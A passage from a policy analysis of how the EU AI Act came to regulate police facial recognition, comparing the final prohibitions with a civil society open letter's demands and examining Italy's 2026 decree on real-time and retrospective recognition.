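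The pressure increased as the negotiations neared their end. In late November 2023, France and six other countries pushed to let police use real-time identification against more types of crime. Greece demanded an explicit exclusion for prisons and border zones. France also wanted to let police search for people by signs of their religious or political beliefs, such as a badge, if those people were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk.

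That month, ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023) asked member states not to let the Act enable "mass and discriminatory surveillance". Its signatories included three of the open letter's drafters, Access Now, Amnesty International and EDRi.

The final talks between Parliament, the Council and the Commission began on 6 December 2023. Henning published the text that the Council proposed during these talks in *The Member States' Wish List*. Parliament wanted a judge to approve retrospective searches, while the Council wanted police only to notify the authorities that they were using a system for such searches. For real-time identification, the Council proposed a list of 19 types of crime, with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and prior approval by a judge except in emergencies.

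Parliament's negotiators were divided. Tudorache supported the Council's demands at least for a time, Henning writes, citing reports by the news site Euractiv. So did Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the Social Democrats in Parliament. Her party was in government in Spain, which was chairing the Council and wanted a deal. Benifei resisted, and Parliament's side eventually drew up counter-demands with more prohibitions. According to an official who spoke to Investigate Europe, the negotiators reached the prohibitions only at six in the morning, after working through the night.

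Under the deal, police could use real-time identification to search for victims of abduction and trafficking, prevent terrorism and find people suspected of serious crimes. Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* reports that they could also use retrospective identification in targeted searches for people convicted or suspected of serious crimes. Parliament had given up its complete ban on real-time use and failed to extend the ban on emotion recognition to police and border authorities. One of its negotiators told Investigate Europe that the fight over national security was "one of the toughest and we lost it".

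Parliament won some concessions. Negotiators cut the list of crimes to 16 and kept the ban on scraping facial images. The deal was much weaker than Parliament's position, but in several respects stricter than the Commission's original draft, which had no ban on scraping or on biometric categorisation. MEPs approved the final law in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

The Council documents are good evidence of what governments wanted, since they record what ambassadors said in private. They are weaker evidence that France decided the outcome, because eight other countries backed France on national security and the Commission's draft had included exceptions for police from the start. France probably made the exemptions broader and harder to remove.

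### How much influence the letter had

The clearest trace of the open letter in the negotiations is the single sentence in the May 2022 letter to MEPs. EDRi had planned to use the open letter this way. There is no sign that the sentence itself changed any MEP's mind.

The wider European campaign has a stronger claim. It had access to the people writing the law, and Parliament's position came close to the three amendments the campaign had requested. Some MEPs were openly allied with it. The Czech Pirate Marcel Kolaja, for example, is on its list of supporters and, in the June 2023 debate, called for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces. Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States* reports that ten MEPs, including Benifei, hosted an event in Parliament with 20 organisations from the campaign towards the end of the negotiations.

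Reclaim Your Face went further and presented Tudorache's announcement as a result of its work, suggesting that the organisations and the 71,000 people who had then signed its petition had a "big influence". He made the announcement after meeting the campaigners, which is consistent with that claim. But the campaign also credited the views of his colleagues in other political groups, and his own group had already voted for the October 2021 resolution. The campaigners, his colleagues or both may have persuaded him. Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* similarly describes Parliament's vote as the culmination of years of work by 80 civil society groups, but that description doesn't show how much they influenced the vote.

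Public pressure probably mattered less than the data protection authorities. The petition closed with 78,092 signatures, less than 8% of the million it needed (Pressenza, 2024). The authorities gave MEPs an official legal argument for a ban that did not depend on trusting campaigners.

Independent research does not settle whether calls for wider prohibitions changed the AI Act. *The E.U.'s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an academic assessment, notes that AlgorithmWatch and various researchers had asked for such prohibitions and that Parliament and the Council addressed some of the researchers' concerns. It does not examine whether the requests caused the changes. A study of that question would have to compare the campaign's proposed wording with the amendments MEPs submitted, and ask the MEPs where their wording came from.

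On present evidence, the European campaign probably helped widen Parliament's ban, but the global letter added little to what European groups were already asking for. Neither had much visible effect on the Council. By November 2023, when three of the letter's drafters appealed to governments, France had been defending the national security exemption for at least a year.

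## What the AI Act prohibits, compared with the demands

The AI Act's list of prohibited practices has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(h) forbids police to use real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces unless they strictly need it for one of three purposes. Two days later, the European Commission published its interpretation of the list in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, as Pingen (2025) notes in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, so the courts will ultimately decide what the article means.

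### When police may identify people in real time

Police may search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may try to prevent an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also look for suspects in 16 listed types of crime, such as terrorism, murder, rape and armed robbery. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

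These exceptions give police no power by themselves. A member state must first pass a law that allows real-time identification, and it can adopt all three purposes, some of them or none. Where no such law exists, the ban has no exceptions. Where one does, police have to take these steps:

1. They complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, a study of whom the system could harm and how. They also register the system in an EU database, in a section closed to the public.
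2. They send a reasoned request to a judicial authority or an independent administrative authority, whose decision binds them. It may approve the request only if there is objective evidence, or clear indications, that the use is necessary and proportionate. The approval has to limit the period, the area and the people sought.
3. They use the system only to confirm the identity of the people they are specifically looking for. They may not take a decision with adverse legal effects on someone because of a match alone.
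4. They notify the national data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act, of each use.

In an emergency, police can start real-time use without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. They can register the system afterwards but must complete the impact assessment before using it. The Commission must publish annual figures on real-time use, which the 2021 draft did not explicitly require.

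These rules would forbid much of what British police do. The man arrested at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival, for example, was wanted for harassment, which is not on the list of crimes.

The Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the rules by waiting a few minutes before running a search. The guidelines treat a delay as significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. After that, the looser rules on retrospective identification apply.

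The Act also covers fewer places than the letter. It counts only physical places as publicly accessible spaces, which excludes social media platforms. It leaves out prisons, border control areas and workplaces that only employees may enter.

Companies that breach the prohibitions risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides to what extent it can fine its own public authorities.

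### The law beside the letter

| Subject | What the letter asked for | What the AI Act does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time use by police | A ban without exceptions | Bans it except for three purposes, under national law and with authorisation | Partly met |
| Retrospective use by police | The same ban | Allows targeted searches, some only with authorisation, and forbids untargeted ones | Partly met |
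| Private operators | A ban on surveillance of public spaces | Regulates remote identification as high-risk without banning it | Not met |
| Scraped face databases | Deletion of illegitimately acquired data and of models built on them | Bans AI systems that build or expand face databases by untargeted scraping | Partly met |
| Biometric categorisation | A ban, including on inferring gender | Bans inferring race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Partly met |
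| Emotion recognition | A ban wherever it enables surveillance | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Partly met |
| National security | A ban that includes intelligence agencies | Does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security | Not met |
| Exports | An end to developing and selling the technology for surveillance | Bans police use of real-time identification, but not its sale | Not met |

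The Act does not fully meet any of the demands, though it comes closest on scraping. It bars companies from using AI to build new databases like the one Clearview AI made from photographs on the internet. But it does not require anyone to delete existing databases or the software trained on them. Data protection law can require deletion. In 2022 Italy's data protection authority fined Clearview €20 million and ordered it to erase its data on people in Italy.

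The ban on biometric categorisation leaves out gender, which was one of the letter's examples. It also exempts the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data, and the exemption specifically mentions police work. The ban on emotion recognition stops an employer from using software to judge whether staff are bored. A border force could still use such software to judge whether a traveller seems nervous. The Act treats that use as high-risk, so it is legal if the system meets requirements such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

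The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matters more than the AI Act for private operators. Article 5 of the AI Act leaves the GDPR, including its strict consent rule, in force for biometric data processed for purposes other than law enforcement. If regulators enforce that rule, the letter's demand for a ban on private surveillance is closer to being law than the table suggests.

Human rights law limits the state even where the AI Act does not apply. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated a man's right to private life by using facial recognition against him after he exercised his freedom of expression. The court asked for a clear legal basis and a strong justification, especially for live recognition, but did not rule out the technology altogether.

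EU law can require a licence to export some surveillance tools if they might be used for internal repression abroad, but licensing is only a check on individual sales.

### Retrospective searches and the 2026 delay

Article 26(10) covers retrospective identification. Police searching for a particular suspect or convicted person must ask a judicial or administrative authority for approval, in advance or within 48 hours. They may search only as far as a specific investigation strictly requires. The article forbids untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a threat of crime or a missing person.

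The approval requirement has an exception for a common kind of search, the "initial identification" of a potential suspect based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. Gialuz (2026), a professor of criminal procedure at the University of Genoa, gives the typical case, in which cameras film a crime and police have the offender's face but not the name. A search of this type led British police to arrest Alvi Choudhury for a burglary. Under the Act, the officers would have needed no approval for the search, but they could not have taken a decision against him based on the match alone.

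The approval requirement was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law appears to have delayed it. noze's *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), an article by an Italian technology company, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the main obligations on standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The delay should cover the approval requirement, because Article 26(10) imposes it on users of high-risk systems and the Act classifies remote biometric identification as high-risk. Until then, police who search recorded footage must follow national law and the EU's data protection directive for police, which allows them to process biometric data only where strictly necessary. The ban on real-time identification stays in force because it is not a high-risk obligation.

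### Italy's decree

Italy has had a moratorium on facial recognition in public places since 2021. Early in 2026 its parliament extended it to 31 December 2027, according to Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), a coalition that had campaigned for the extension. But the moratorium has always had an exception for fighting crime, if the data protection authority gives a favourable opinion. Earlier in 2021 the authority had rejected a live recognition system that the interior ministry wanted, because it lacked a sufficient legal basis.

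In June 2026 the government proposed such a law. Camera dei Deputati's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026) contains the draft decree the government sent to parliament. Under the draft, a provincial police chief or another senior commander could ask a public prosecutor for permission to use real-time identification to prevent a serious threat or find a missing person or victim. The request would have to name the people sought, the area and the databases. Permission would last up to 15 days, and the prosecutor could renew it repeatedly while the conditions still applied.

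In an emergency, police could start after telling the prosecutor, even orally. They then had 24 hours to make a formal request, and the prosecutor had another 24 to decide. If police broke these rules, nobody could use the results. That is close to, but narrower than, the letter's demand that courts exclude all biometric matches as evidence.

The choice of a prosecutor was controversial. Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, so the government could argue that they met the Act's requirement for a judicial authority. Gialuz told a parliamentary committee that European law did not strictly require a judge for preventive use, but that a judge would be better. He pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice had refused to let prosecutors approve access to communications data in investigations they were running. A prosecutor asked to approve preventive surveillance might not be running an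 investigation, but would still depend on the same police commanders for staff in other cases.

#### Storing the faces of everyone who enters

The most disputed part of the draft was Article 10, on retrospective recognition. It let police add facial recognition to existing camera systems at places and events with public order needs. The cameras would record biometric data from the face of everyone who entered and store it locally for seven days. At events with electronic tickets, the system would also store each person's name and seat number.

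If 40,000 people enter a football stadium and one of them later throws a flare, police could take the thrower's face from the footage, compare it with the 40,000 stored faces and get a name and seat number. The draft allowed this comparison only after an offence, and only for people police already suspected. But by then the system would have processed the faces of 39,999 people who had done nothing wrong. The organiser could pay for the equipment and lend it to the police free of charge.

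The draft presented this as retrospective identification because the comparison came later. *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026) reports that the government maintained biometric processing would take place only after an offence. But the draft provided for "automated processing" of people's biometric data as they entered.

In July the data protection authority objected that processing the faces of everyone present did not seem consistent with Article 26(10), which allows targeted searches for suspects and convicted people. It wanted the decree to state that analysis could begin only after a crime, and it found the definition of the places too broad. Gialuz shared this concern. He thought that stations and squares might come under permanent surveillance, and he noted that the draft allowed searches for any offence, however minor. The draft also had no general procedure for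 approving retrospective searches. He thought the government had applied the Act's exception for initial identification to a different situation, in which police already had a suspect.

At the end of July a Commission spokesperson reminded Italy that the Act prohibits real-time identification in public spaces "barring strictly limited exceptions", and said the Commission did not want AI to monitor people's daily movements. The government answered that Italy would continue to respect EU law, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto* (2026). The Commission's statement was politically awkward for the government, but it did not settle whether Article 10, which concerned retrospective recognition, was legal.

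#### What changed in August

The cabinet approved a revised decree on 4 August. The main change was to the stored data. According to noze, the cameras now collect images without processing them biometrically in advance, and police can start facial recognition only after a confirmed offence. The cabinet also added rules on deleting the reference database and a guarantee that police would not expand it.

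This meets part of the authority's objection, but the practical difference is smaller than it seems. Studio Cataldi's *IA*, a summary of the published decree, explains that at certain places and events police can still link images of people's faces to the identity data from their tickets, and that the system keeps the data for seven days. Software can turn stored photographs into biometric data very quickly, so the people in them now depend on a rule about when police may run that software, rather than on the files not existing.

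The role of the prosecutor changed less. Sky TG24 described a double check by a prosecutor and a judge. Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) reports that the deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, spoke of control divided between the two, without explaining how. According to noze, a prosecutor approves preventive use, while a judge approves real-time searches for suspects. If so, each request goes to only one of them, which most people would not call a double check.

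The decree became Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026. The government published it on 15 September, and its rules took effect on 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). The next day, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reported that deployment had begun, but this may refer to the new legal power rather than to cameras in operation. The June draft left minimum standards of accuracy and reliability to a later ministerial decree, and it is not clear that Italian police have yet used live recognition under the new rules.

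### A ban or a permission?

Campaigners and the Act's negotiators disagree about what Article 5(1)(h) does. EDRi and its allies say it legitimises live facial recognition, because EU law now lists the circumstances in which police may use it. After the December 2023 political deal, Amnesty International called the failure to ban public mass surveillance a "devastating global precedent". The negotiators say they kept a general ban with narrow exceptions. Benifei, one of the negotiators, accused the Italian government of going against the spirit of the law and asked the Commission what it would do about the decree.

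The negotiators described the law more accurately. The Act authorises no deployment, and police in a country without a national law on the subject may not use live recognition at all. But the campaigners also made a political prediction, and Italy provides some evidence for it. The Italian government presented its decree as bringing national law into line with the AI Act, although the Act did not oblige Italy to allow real-time identification. The 53 organisations that wrote to MEPs in 2022 had expected governments to use the exceptions in this way.

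The same case also shows that the Act's limits have some effect. The data protection authority based its objection on Article 26(10), even though that article did not yet apply, and the government then dropped the advance processing of everyone's biometric data. Without the Act, the authority would have had to rely on more general rules about necessity and proportionality.

Campaigners see some value in the prohibitions because, in their view, the Act sets a precedent that some uses of AI are unacceptable and that lawmakers can ban them. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls it the first law in the world to draw such lines. The precedent matters to the letter's argument because its drafters had to persuade governments that a ban was a realistic alternative to safeguards.

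The Act also lets member states adopt stricter laws on both real-time and retrospective identification, so a national parliament could forbid its police to use either. Antigone, an Italian organisation that defends rights in the criminal justice system, urged the government to choose the more protective option wherever the Act offered one.
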